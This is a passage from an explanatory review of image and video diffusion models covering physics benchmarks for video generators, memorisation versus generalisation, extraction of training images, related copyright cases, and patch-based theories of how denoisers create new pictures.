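The generated motion barely followed the stated numbers. In correct simulated videos, the rank correlation between the stated gravity and the recovered gravity was 0.77, and for the ten generators it lay between −0.13 and 0.16. The generator with the smallest gravity error was MiniMax-H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Told that the scene was under the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², it produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², somewhat more than the Earth's. Its typical gravity error was 73.5%, compared with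 3.6% when the same procedure was run on correct videos. (Part of that error comes from videos whose motion was too unclear to measure, which Li and colleagues counted as 100% wrong.)

This test may measure how well a generator reads the prompt rather than what it has learned about physics. Captions on ordinary videos hardly ever give gravity in metres per second squared, so a generator could have learned how things fall on Earth and still be unable to use the number. In the study by Kang and colleagues, by contrast, the speed was visible in the opening frames. But Li and colleagues also tested pairs of scenes in which a small change, such as a slightly faster book, reverses the outcome. The best generator got both outcomes right in 42.1% of the pairs that could be judged, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each video. The prompts for these pairs partly described what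 would happen, and when they didn't, no generator got above 12%.

The last figure is relevant to a concern raised in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt mentions falling. Some of what looks like physics in a demonstration clip may well be the model following the prompt.

Training on suitable examples helps. Li and colleagues trained one of the ten models, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, further on 16 kinds of interaction and tested it on four others. On those four, the gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the version, and the speed error fell from 93.1% to at most 16.4%. These tests resemble Kang and colleagues' tests of new combinations, where more varied training also helped. They used no new objects and no values outside the training range, so they don't show whether the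 model can extrapolate.

### Looking plausible and being right

Physics-IQ compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. To build it, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*) filmed 66 small experiments on solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism, each twice from three angles. A generator receives the opening of a recording, or a single frame, and has to produce the next five seconds.

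Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the test and found unclear prompts or irrelevant movement in more than half of the samples. Their corrected prompts describe the set-up and what sets the event off without giving away the result. Their score for one sample is

$$s=\frac14\left[\min\left(1,\frac{r_{\mathrm{MSE}}}{v_{\mathrm{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{m}\min\left(1,\frac{v_m}{r_m}\right)\right]$$

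Each $v$ compares the generated video with the first recording, and each $r$ compares the second recording with the first. MSE is the average squared difference between pixels. The sum runs over three measures of overlap: where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. A score of 100% means the generated video is as close to the real event as a repeat of the experiment would be.

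With the improved prompts, six generators scored between 25.3 and 34.8 out of 100 in the June audit. By October, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) lists 42.7 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super and 39.8 for MiniMax-H3, both starting from a single image. Its own method takes the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano to 45.8 from an image and 52.1 from a clip. It does so by feeding in another network's forecast of how the scene will develop, and by choosing one of ten partly generated videos to finish. As with rewritten prompts, some of the credit belongs to a component other than the generator. (The 62.6 that Rädsch and colleagues give as the record on the original Physics-IQ uses a different formula and is not comparable.)

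Scores that seem to measure physics can change for other reasons. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in October 2025 and 12.7 with the same prompts in April 2026. Better prompts raised the lower score to 25.3, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement, which changes almost every pixel regardless of what the objects in the scene are doing.

The same generators get nearly perfect scores on a different test. *WorldModelBench* (2025) marks whether each video obeys five laws, for instance that solid objects don't pass through each other and that unsupported objects don't float. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports that Cosmos 3 Nano scores 4.50 out of 5 on this test and 30.2 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified. The two results are consistent because a video can show the wrong outcome without breaking any of the five laws, for example if a ball rolls off the left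 side of a table when the real one rolled off the right. Video generators have become good at producing plausible events but are much less good at producing what would actually happen.

Measures that compare frames directly can be misleading here. Li and colleagues found that repeating the first frame for the whole video scored better than all ten generators on three standard measures of similarity to the correct video. Of the 2,385 generated videos they checked for both gravity and outcome, 929 had the right outcome despite a large gravity error, and 48 had roughly the right gravity but the wrong outcome.

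Even a high score on Physics-IQ would not show what mechanism produced it. *VDAWorld* (2025) describes a system in which a vision-language model turns the opening image into a simulation with explicit objects and laws, then runs it. This system was competitive with leading video generators on Physics-IQ. It is a real case of Block's argument about outputs and mechanisms, which used an imaginary machine. The pattern of failures is a better clue to the mechanism. According to *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally do worse when an event involves several laws in sequence, such as when an object's speed and direction after a collision determine how it begins to fall. A simulator passes these quantities on automatically, and the drop in performance suggests that video generators do not do so reliably.

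### Tasks that nobody trained the generator to do

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) make the best case for something more general in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's video generator Veo 3 an image and an instruction for each of 62 tasks, with no further training, and examined 12 attempts at each. The tasks included finding edges, removing backgrounds, showing which objects float and moving a mouse through a maze. They then measured performance on seven tasks more carefully. Altogether they analysed 18,384 videos.

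The most striking result was on 5×5 mazes, where Veo 3 produced a legal path from start to goal in at least one of ten attempts for 78% of mazes. Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, did so for 14%. A 5×5 grid allows more than 500 million mazes in which exactly one path joins any two squares, so Veo 3 is very unlikely to have been reproducing memorised solutions. Veo 3 also matched Google's image editor Nano Banana at outlining separate objects, but it did not match specialised systems.

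Google's service passes the instruction through a language model before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some tasks, such as sudoku. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. They argue that their figures for Veo 3 are a lower bound on its ability, because a different prompt or starting image might work better. In one symmetry test, the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points.

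But this sensitivity also suggests that the model depends on familiar material. Veo 3 outlined objects better when the instructions asked for a green background than for a white one, scoring 0.74 against 0.66. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the many green-screen videos in circulation may explain this. A general procedure for separating objects shouldn't depend on the background colour. On puzzles that required reflecting or rotating a shape, Veo 3 did worse than guessing, which points to a systematic error. Google has not published the training data, so "untrained" means only that nobody set out to teach these tasks. The model may still have seen examples of them, since videos of people solving mazes are easy to find online.

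### The same network as a judge

If a generator's ability to draw a cat rests on information about what cats look like, the same network should be able to recognise one. A denoiser can serve as a classifier without any further training. An experimenter adds noise to a photograph $x$, has the denoiser clean it up under each of several captions $c$, and chooses the caption that gives the smallest average error:

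$$\hat c=\arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\sigma}\,\lVert D_\theta(x+\sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ c)-x\rVert^2$$

This works because the training objective, suitably weighted, bounds the probability the model gives an image. If the captions "a cat" and "a dog" are equally likely beforehand, and the photograph is more probable under "a cat", that caption is the better guess.

Clark and Jaini (2023) tested Google's Imagen as a classifier in *Text-to-image diffusion models are zero shot classifiers* and found it competitive with CLIP. Imagen also passed tests of attribute binding that CLIP failed. With Geirhos, they later tested it on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and Imagen classified them by shape 99% of the time. Shape had the lowest priority in Kang and colleagues' toy videos, so the order of priority found there is evidently not a general property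 of diffusion models.

Video generators can be tested in the same way. *LikePhys* (2025) uses pairs of simulated clips that are identical except for one violation of physics, such as a ball that bounces too high or a shadow that points the wrong way, and checks which clip the generator treats as more probable. Esmati and colleagues instead trained probes on the activations of video generators. Probes on the best generator distinguished possible from impossible events with about 81% accuracy, even though such generators often produce impossible events.

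People can usually judge a painting long before they can paint one. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West, Lu and colleagues proposed that generative models may learn to produce expert-looking work before they can judge it, because training directly teaches them to produce it. In their experiments, models often matched or beat people at producing text and images but did worse than people at choosing the right answer or answering questions about the output.

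In the image tests, Midjourney made the pictures and other networks, including CLIP, judged them. The results show a gap between two products, and they cannot show that Midjourney's denoiser lacks the information needed to judge. The experiments that use a denoiser as a classifier test a single network in both roles, and their results count against the strong form of the paradox.

### Which explanations these results exclude

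Kang and colleagues' networks handled collisions at speeds that the researchers had removed from the training set, so they cannot have been replaying whole training examples. Veo 3 is also very unlikely to have done so with the mazes. Both could still be reusing smaller pieces of training examples or blending similar cases.

The position scores rule out the idea that current image generators treat a prompt as an unordered list of words, though they did not rule it out for FLUX.1. The classifier results show that a generator does more than produce images, since something in it can also tell a cat from a dog.

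The small networks of Kang and colleagues failed outside their training range, which rules out their having learned a general law of motion. The evidence for large generators is less complete. The *PhysResponse* results rule out a simulator that takes gravity, friction and speed from the prompt and computes what follows. They fit equally well with an internal rule for ordinary falling that the prompt can't adjust and with a memory of many falls. The blind spots show that a generator's pictures don't mirror the proportions of its training data, at least for the four older systems at their usual settings.

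## Memorising and generalising

Kang and colleagues' networks handled some collisions that were missing from their training data, so they were not simply replaying it. But the training objective favours replaying. A short calculation shows that, for any finite set of training images, the denoiser with the lowest possible training error can generate only copies of those images.

### The ideal denoiser

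Suppose the training set contains $n$ images, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and the program picks each equally often. It adds noise and gets $z = x_i + \sigma\epsilon$. Any of the $n$ images could have produced this $z$, given the right noise. Because the noise follows a bell curve, the probability that $x_i$ was the source is proportional to $e^{-\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which shrinks quickly as the distance between $z$ and $x_i$ grows. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible sources, each weighted by its probability:

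$$D^*(z,\sigma)=\frac{\sum_{i} x_i\, e^{-\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i} e^{-\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This is the ideal denoiser for that training set. It has no parameters to train.

The smallest interesting case is an "image" of one pixel and a training set of two, $-1$ and $+1$. The formula then simplifies to

$$D^*(z,\sigma)=\frac{e^{-(z-1)^2/2\sigma^2}-e^{-(z+1)^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-(z-1)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-(z+1)^2/2\sigma^2}}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{z}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

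At noise level 1, a noisy value of $z=0.3$ could easily have come from either point, and the estimate is 0.29. At noise level 0.3, the estimate is 0.997, because $+1$ is nearly 800 times more likely than $-1$ to have been the source.

Under the sampling rule from the first section, a sampler that starts at the value 0.3 and lowers the noise level from 1 to 0.3, then 0.1, then zero moves to 0.29, then 0.76, then 1.00. By symmetry, a start at $-0.3$ ends at $-1$. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent formula for real images and notes that it inevitably recreates training images unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

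We could get a more useful denoiser from the same two points by assuming they are a sample from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best denoiser for that curve is $z/(1+\sigma^2)$, which at $z=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.3$ gives 0.28 instead of 0.997. A sampler using it would produce values all along the curve, nearly all of them new. But its average squared error on the two training points at that noise level is about 0.08, compared with below 0.01 for the ideal denoiser, so the training objective penalises the differences that let it produce new values.

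A network that met the training objective perfectly would copy its training data, so the objective doesn't show what a real generator has learned. Any novelty comes from the ways in which a real network falls short of it. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) demonstrates this in a two-dimensional example where the denoiser's error is controlled. Without error, generation converges sharply on the training points, but with some error it follows a smoother path and no longer reproduces them exactly.

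Not every error helps. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) separates novelty, meaning that the outputs are not copies, from fidelity, meaning that they look as though they came from the same source as the training data. A generator of pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity. Researchers need to explain why networks err in a way that yields plausible new faces.

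### Two networks with no training images in common

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) reports an unusually direct test of whether a generator depends on its particular training images. The researchers shrank photographs of celebrities' faces to 80×80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and formed two sets with no image in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each set, then started both networks from the same noise.

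With up to 100 images per set, each network produced near copies of images in its own set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the images in either set. At that set size, the network was also as good at denoising new photographs as the ones it had trained on.

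The two networks had no training photographs in common, so they should have produced different faces if each had been copying or blending a few particular photographs. The similarity of their faces is therefore better evidence of generalisation than a search that finds no match, which may only mean that the search was poor. It does not rule out that the networks assembled faces from small pieces, because two large sets of faces contain many similar patches of skin and hair.

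The two networks did not always agree. From one starting noise, they diverged about halfway through denoising and produced different faces. Even when they agreed, they could have been making the same mistakes, because they had the same design and were trained on images from the same celebrity collection.

In another experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of 100,000 face images, using the same random rearrangement for every image. This destroys no information, and the best possible denoiser would do equally well, since it could restore the order, remove the noise and rearrange the pixels again. But their network did much worse than it had on ordinary faces. Its success with ordinary faces therefore depends partly on a design suited to pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related.

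They also examined which parts of a noisy picture their networks preserve. For a given noisy input $z$, the output is a weighted sum of patterns:

$$D(z)=\sum_k a_k\,(p_k\cdot z)\,p_k$$

Here each $p_k$ is a pattern, $p_k\cdot z$ is how strongly that pattern is present in the input, and $a_k$ is the fraction of it that the network keeps. Both the patterns and the fractions change with the input. The patterns with large $a_k$ were waves that followed the outlines and smooth regions of each picture. A network trained on a single face at varying brightness also kept some of these waves, although the best denoiser for that training set would keep only the face. The tendency to keep such waves evidently comes from the network and how it is trained, as well as from the data. This tendency suits photographs, which consist largely of smooth regions with edges between them.

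### When copying begins

The same network can generate new images at one point in its training and copies later, so the number of training images doesn't alone determine whether it copies. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32×32 pixels and generated 10,000 images at each of many points in training. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

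For a network with 4 million parameters, image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Between the point of best quality and the start of copying, the network produces good images that are not copies. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 training images, copying would start before the images are good.

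Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later for larger training sets even when every training step used every image, so the delay does not depend on the network processing each image less often. They attribute it to networks learning smooth functions before steep ones. In the two-point example, the ideal denoiser at noise level 0.1 has a slope of 100 near zero, while the denoiser that generates new values has a slope of about 1. A network would learn something like the gentle slope early on and take much longer to learn the steep one. Bonnaire and colleagues also derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network in which only one layer learns.

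Marion and Wu tested this on CIFAR-10, with training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 colour photographs and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. Copying again began after a training time proportional to the number of images. Larger networks began copying sooner but also reached better quality beforehand, so a simple ratio of parameters to images can't explain both effects. The usual quality scores didn't reveal the copying. FID changed in almost the same way whether it was measured against training images or unseen ones, even as the network went from generating new images to copying.

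Marion and Wu found that the distance between the generated images and the real distribution fell, rose and fell again. They had predicted that it would fall steadily until copying began. They could not explain the result, and they did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

They conclude that large generators mostly don't copy because nobody trains them long enough for copying to start. They consider that question essentially settled, but think it is still open what a network learns before that point. Their explanation seems right for the typical training image, but it is a large extrapolation from thousands of tiny pictures to billions of large ones. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) still calls the location of the transition a mystery for powerful models and complex data.

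The transition also has an intermediate stage. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) varied network size on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches, and found that smaller networks stop copying at smaller training-set sizes. Near the boundary, for every network size, there was a brief surge of "spurious patterns", which are stable outputs that a network keeps returning to even though they match no training image. A network whose outputs match no training image therefore hasn't necessarily learned the general distribution.

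### Near copies from released generators

A generator can produce new images almost all the time and still have memorised a few of its training images. The ideal denoiser suggests which ones are at risk. An image that occurs 100 times in the training set gets 100 times the weight in the average. A prompt restricts the average to images with matching captions. If only one image has a matching caption, the ideal denoiser returns that image at every noise level, even from pure noise.

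In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for near copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical, then compared those pictures with the training images. They found 94 near copies by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 when they included copies recognised by eye. Most showed a recognisable person.

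That is about one near copy for every 3,200 captions, and these were the captions most likely to produce one. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This search covered only duplicated images and can't show how often unique images are copied, so Nasr and colleagues also tried the 10,000 most unusual images and extracted none.

Google's Imagen, a larger model, was more prone to memorising its training images. Nasr and colleagues extracted 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images and 3 of its 500 most unusual ones, none of which had duplicates. So duplication greatly raises the risk of memorisation but isn't necessary for it. They also trained 16 generators, each on half of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, and recovered 1,280 training images from about a million outputs. Removing near-duplicates before training only reduced that number to 986.

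*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports a much higher rate for Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated 9,000 pictures from randomly chosen training captions and compared them with 12 million of the more than 2 billion training images. About 1.88% scored at least 0.5 on a measure of similarity, a level at which they saw significant copying. The two rates are compatible because Somepalli and colleagues also counted a copied object or background in an otherwise new picture. For instance, adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time. The true rate of partial copying was probably higher, because they searched only a small fraction of the training data.

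In their results, duplication goes with close copying but not with resemblance in general. Training images that outputs matched very closely had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image and 3.1 for the training image nearest to a typical output.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a quicker test for memorisation. After a single denoising step, a memorised prompt gives a sharp picture, while an ordinary prompt gives a blur, as one would expect from an average over many images. Exact copies also came more often from images that were duplicated together with their captions, which fits the prediction from the ideal denoiser.

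Webster then tested other generators with the prompts that had produced copies in Stable Diffusion 1. Besides exact copies, Webster found "template" copies, in which most of the picture is identical but one part varies, such as the carpet in a furniture advertisement.

| Generator | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 |
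| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 |
| Deep Image Floyd | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 |

Removing duplicates appears to have eliminated most exact copies but only about half of the template copies. This makes sense because a filter that compares whole images will treat the same room with two different carpets as two images. The counts should not be read as rates, because Webster tried only about 100 prompts on Midjourney, by hand, and prompts selected on Stable Diffusion 1 would miss anything that only another generator had memorised.

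Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, searched for memorised images without using captions, unlike the searches of released generators described so far. They added a large amount of noise to a picture, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it without a prompt, and repeated this thousands of times. Most pictures changed from cycle to cycle, but sometimes the process settled on one scene. In one run, a room with a yellow chair persisted for more than 2,000 cycles, although the noise nearly obliterated it each time. A reverse image search found the same room on shopping websites, where sellers paste different artworks onto its wall. Other stable scenes were stock photographs and watermarks. Some memorised images therefore hardly ever appear in normal use, and counts based on prompts will miss them.

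There is little comparable evidence about newer generators. *Finding DoRI* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts, so other models couldn't be studied in the same way. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) calls exact copying much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data, but cites Webster's counts from 2023. Extraction rates for the leading generators of late 2026 are unknown, and outsiders usually can't check an apparent copy from a closed model against its training data.

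### What the file size excludes

A common argument against copying is that the model file is too small to hold the training images. Nasr and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters, which take up about 1.8 billion bytes at 16 bits each. Divided among 2 billion training images, that is 0.9 bytes per image, which can represent fewer than 256 different values. Nasr and colleagues count only 160 million training images, which would allow 11 bytes each. Both figures are far below the 3,072 bytes needed for an uncompressed 32×32-pixel colour thumbnail.

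So the file cannot contain a recognisable copy of every training image, or even of a large share of them. But this limit is based on an average, and a network may use more of its capacity for some images than for others. If each copy took one parameter for each of the 16,384 numbers in a compressed 512×512 image, the 109 near copies that Nasr and colleagues found would take up only 0.2% of the network, and thousands more would fit. There would also be room for fragments that many images share, such as the sofa.

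Lack of space to store the training images also doesn't explain why generators produce new ones. Marion and Wu's standard network had about 93 million parameters, while their largest training set contained about 50 million pixel values. Yet the network produced varied new images before it began copying its training images.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an "infringing copy" under UK law, because they do not store or reproduce the photographs used to train the model. The court did not decide whether the training itself was lawful, since Getty had dropped that part of its claim.

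For nearly all the training images, the storage arithmetic supports the court's description. The extracted images fit that description less well. Given the right caption, the generator reproduces them almost pixel for pixel, so the weights must contain the information needed to do so, though not as picture files. Whether that makes the weights a copy depends on the legal meaning of "copy", and Nasr and colleagues had already noted that technical and legal experts disagree about whether such a network "contains" its training data. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

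## Are images assembled from pieces of training images?

In the London case, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights are a copy of its photographs. Three artists in California, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, had already made a stronger claim when they sued Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023. They argued that Stable Diffusion stores compressed copies of its training images and makes every new picture out of them, and they called it a "21st-century collage tool". Stability AI later filed their complaint as an exhibit in another case, and it is available in Justia's record of that case, *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc* (2023).

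A collage consists of recognisable pieces cut from particular pictures. The artists also described a different process, in which the generator can only interpolate, or mathematically blend, its stored copies of training images. A blend of two portraits contains no intact part of either. The artists accepted that an output is unlikely to closely match any one training image, so failing to find a match would not refute them. Both of their accounts require the model to store a copy of every training image, and its file is far too small for that.

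Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a law firm, said soon afterwards that the description may not capture how such generators work. In October 2023 a judge dismissed all but one of the claims but let the artists amend them, according to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. In such a ruling, a judge decides whether a complaint makes a valid legal claim, not whether its account of the technology is right. The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al. (3:23-cv-00201)* lists two amended complaints since the ruling.

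### How large is a piece?

To test the collage claim, we must first decide what counts as a piece. If a piece is a single pixel, the claim is true of every picture. A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take about 16.8 million values, and two billion training images of 512×512 pixels contain about $5\times10^{14}$ pixels. Practically every colour occurs among them, so one could build any picture from training pixels, including a photograph taken tomorrow. If a piece is a whole image, the claim means the generator only copies training images, which is false of nearly all its outputs.

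The answer is also unclear for pieces of intermediate size. A 3×3 patch of colour pixels can take about $10^{65}$ values, so exact matches should be rare. But most small patches of real photographs are nearly uniform or contain one edge, so a large collection will have something close to almost any of them. The result depends on how close a match has to be and whether a piece may be shifted, turned or recoloured. A fair test would also need to compare generated pictures with new photographs that are not in the training set. If patches from both match the training set equally closely, the matches are no evidence of copying.

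Some outputs clearly contain pieces of training images. Somepalli and colleagues found that about a fifth of their "Canvas Wall Art Print" pictures showed a sofa recognisable from particular training images in an otherwise new scene. "Collage" is a fair word for those pictures, but it may not describe ordinary outputs.

A theory of assembly can be tested without choosing the size and the tolerance after the fact. If no noise is added after the start, the starting noise determines which picture a given network produces. The theory can therefore predict that picture, and the prediction can turn out wrong. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) worked out such a theory in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

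### A denoiser that looks through a small window

Kamb and Ganguli began with the ideal denoiser, which can only reproduce training images, and asked what stops a real network from matching it. They found two restrictions in networks built only from convolutions.

- **Locality:** each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby input pixels.
- **Equivariance:** shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. The network therefore processes a given patch in the same way wherever it occurs.

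They then derived the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. For the pixel at position $u$, let $\Omega_u$ be the window around it and $z_{\Omega_u}$ the part of the noisy picture inside that window. Let $p$ run over every patch of the same size, from every position in every training image, and let $p_0$ be the central pixel of that patch. In the notation of the ideal denoiser, the result is

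$$D(z,\sigma)_u=\frac{\sum_{p} p_0\, e^{-\lVert z_{\Omega_u}-p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{p} e^{-\lVert z_{\Omega_u}-p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

To estimate one pixel, the formula compares the noisy patch around it with every training patch. It weights each training patch by how likely it is to be the clean version of the noisy one, then takes the weighted average of the training patches' central pixels. It repeats this for every pixel at every denoising step.

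Replacing whole images with patches is the only change from the ideal denoiser, but it is enough to produce new pictures. In the ideal denoiser, all pixels share one set of weights, so the whole picture moves towards a single training image. With patches, each pixel has its own weights, so distant parts of the picture can move towards different training images. Neighbouring windows overlap, which keeps neighbouring pixels roughly in agreement. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, every pixel in the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles that pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

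Most of the novelty in the generated images comes from locality. With that constraint alone, the best denoiser produces mosaics in which every piece keeps its original position, so an eye can come only from the same place in a training photograph. If the only constraint is equivariance, it just produces training images shifted sideways or up and down.

The formula includes blending as well as assembly. At high noise, many patches have similar weights and the estimate is an average of them, while at low noise one patch has most of the weight. Both processes the artists described would therefore occur, at different stages of generating the same picture.

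The window also shrinks during generation. Kamb and Ganguli measured which input pixels affected the central output pixel in their trained networks. The region was wide at high noise and only about 3×3 pixels by the last few steps. They cannot predict these sizes from first principles, so at each step they compared the network's noise estimates with those of the formula at several window sizes and kept the size that matched best. The theory therefore relies on one number per denoising step that is fitted to the network it is meant to explain.

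Small windows at late steps may explain a familiar kind of error. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produce trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produces them too when started from the same noise. When the window is less than about five pixels wide, the calculation for one trouser leg does not depend on how many others there are.

### Two training images of sixteen pixels

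A small case shows how much depends on the window. Kamb and Ganguli use a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. Let each be 4×4 pixels, with black as −1 and white as +1. The patch formula then reduces to

$$D(z,\sigma)_u=\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{v\in\Omega_u} z_v\right)$$

A pixel moves towards white if the noisy values in its window add up to more than zero, and towards black if they add up to less.

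If the window covers the whole picture, this is the ideal denoiser. All 16 pixels have the same sum, so they all move the same way, and only two outputs are possible. If the window is a single pixel, each pixel depends only on its own starting noise. This gives $2^{16}=65{,}536$ equally likely outputs. All but two are new, and most look like static.

A 3×3 window lies between these extremes. Kamb and Ganguli show that every pixel in the finished picture must then have the majority colour of its own window. If windows wrap around the edges of the picture, 188 of the 65,536 patterns meet this condition. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, but a single black pixel on white does not. A chessboard also qualifies, because each pixel has the same colour as its four diagonal neighbours, and together they make up five of the window's nine pixels.

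### Testing the formula picture by picture

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of network without attention, a U-Net and a ResNet, which here is a stack of eight convolutional layers. In the ResNet, an output pixel can depend on a window of at most 17×17 pixels. They ran each network and the formula from the same 100 starting noises and compared the two pictures pixel by pixel. Their measure, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in one picture that the other accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect match. For the ResNet, the medians were:

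| Training images | Patch formula | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |

So the training images and the fitted window sizes are enough to calculate quite accurately what a small convolutional network will draw. No earlier theory had predicted individual new pictures this well. But the ideal denoiser's scores show that even a wrong theory can do fairly well, since any denoiser that starts from the same noise tends to put light and dark in similar places.

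These are also the best results, from networks that took 150 denoising steps. With 20 steps, the ResNet medians fall to between 0.90 and 0.94, and Kamb and Ganguli don't know why. The U-Net medians range from 0.85 to 0.93 at 150 steps. All the pictures were tiny, at most 32×32 pixels, and none of the networks took a text prompt.

On faces, the U-Net better matched a different version of the formula, in which patches keep their original positions. That version scored 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the version in which patches can come from anywhere. A U-Net's window can cover the whole picture, including the edges, so the network can determine where each pixel is. This information is useful when the eyes are in roughly the same place in every training image.

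Kamb and Ganguli also tried the unchanged formula on an existing U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10. The median was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. They sorted the network's pictures into three rough groups. In the largest, the network produced a recognisable object that resembled the formula's less coherent mosaic, often with a smoother background and a sharper boundary around the object. The other two groups were coherent pictures that looked little like the mosaic and incoherent pictures that closely matched it. Attention, which nearly all large generators have, evidently adds coordination between distant regions that the patch theory lacks.

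### Patches in networks that are not convolutional

The theory derives locality from convolutions, so a transformer should not show it. But Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, found that transformers behave in much the same way as U-Nets. They measured how far the estimates of two U-Nets and two transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, were from those of the ideal denoiser. All four networks were close to it at low and high noise, but departed from it between noise levels of about 0.3 and 10, where their errors looked alike.

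They also measured how sensitive one U-Net's output pixels were to each input pixel. Half of the total sensitivity fell within a 3×3 patch at a noise level of 0.03, and within a 13×13 patch at a level of 30. This U-Net had attention and could have used the whole picture.

Niedoba and colleagues built their own patch denoiser from these observations. Unlike Kamb and Ganguli's formula, it compares a patch only with training patches from the same position, and it averages the estimates from all the overlapping patches to get each output pixel. In the better version, the patches follow the regions to which the network is sensitive instead of being square. Niedoba and colleagues generated pictures with this denoiser and used a network made for detecting copied images to compare them with the networks' pictures from the same noise. The average similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the ideal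 denoiser. Researchers have used 0.6 as the threshold for calling one picture a copy of another, so the resemblance is strong. The denoiser's pictures are worse than a network's, because small errors in the middle of the process build up.

### An explanation without pieces

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, that networks rely on nearby pixels mainly because nearby pixels in photographs are alike, regardless of the network's design.

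Their main evidence is a much older method, the Wiener filter, which is the best possible denoiser among those that compute each output pixel as a fixed weighted sum of the input pixels. If $\mu$ is the average training image and $\Sigma$ the covariance, which records how each pair of pixels varies together, it is

$$D(z,\sigma)=\mu+\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The denoiser $z/(1+\sigma^2)$ in the previous section's two-point example was a Wiener filter for one pixel. A Wiener filter for whole images has no convolutions or built-in window, yet Lukoianov and colleagues found that its output at each pixel depends on nearby pixels in much the same way as a trained network's does.

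Two pixels are enough to see why. Suppose both have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. When the filter estimates one of them, the weight on the other pixel, relative to the weight on the pixel itself, is

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}$$

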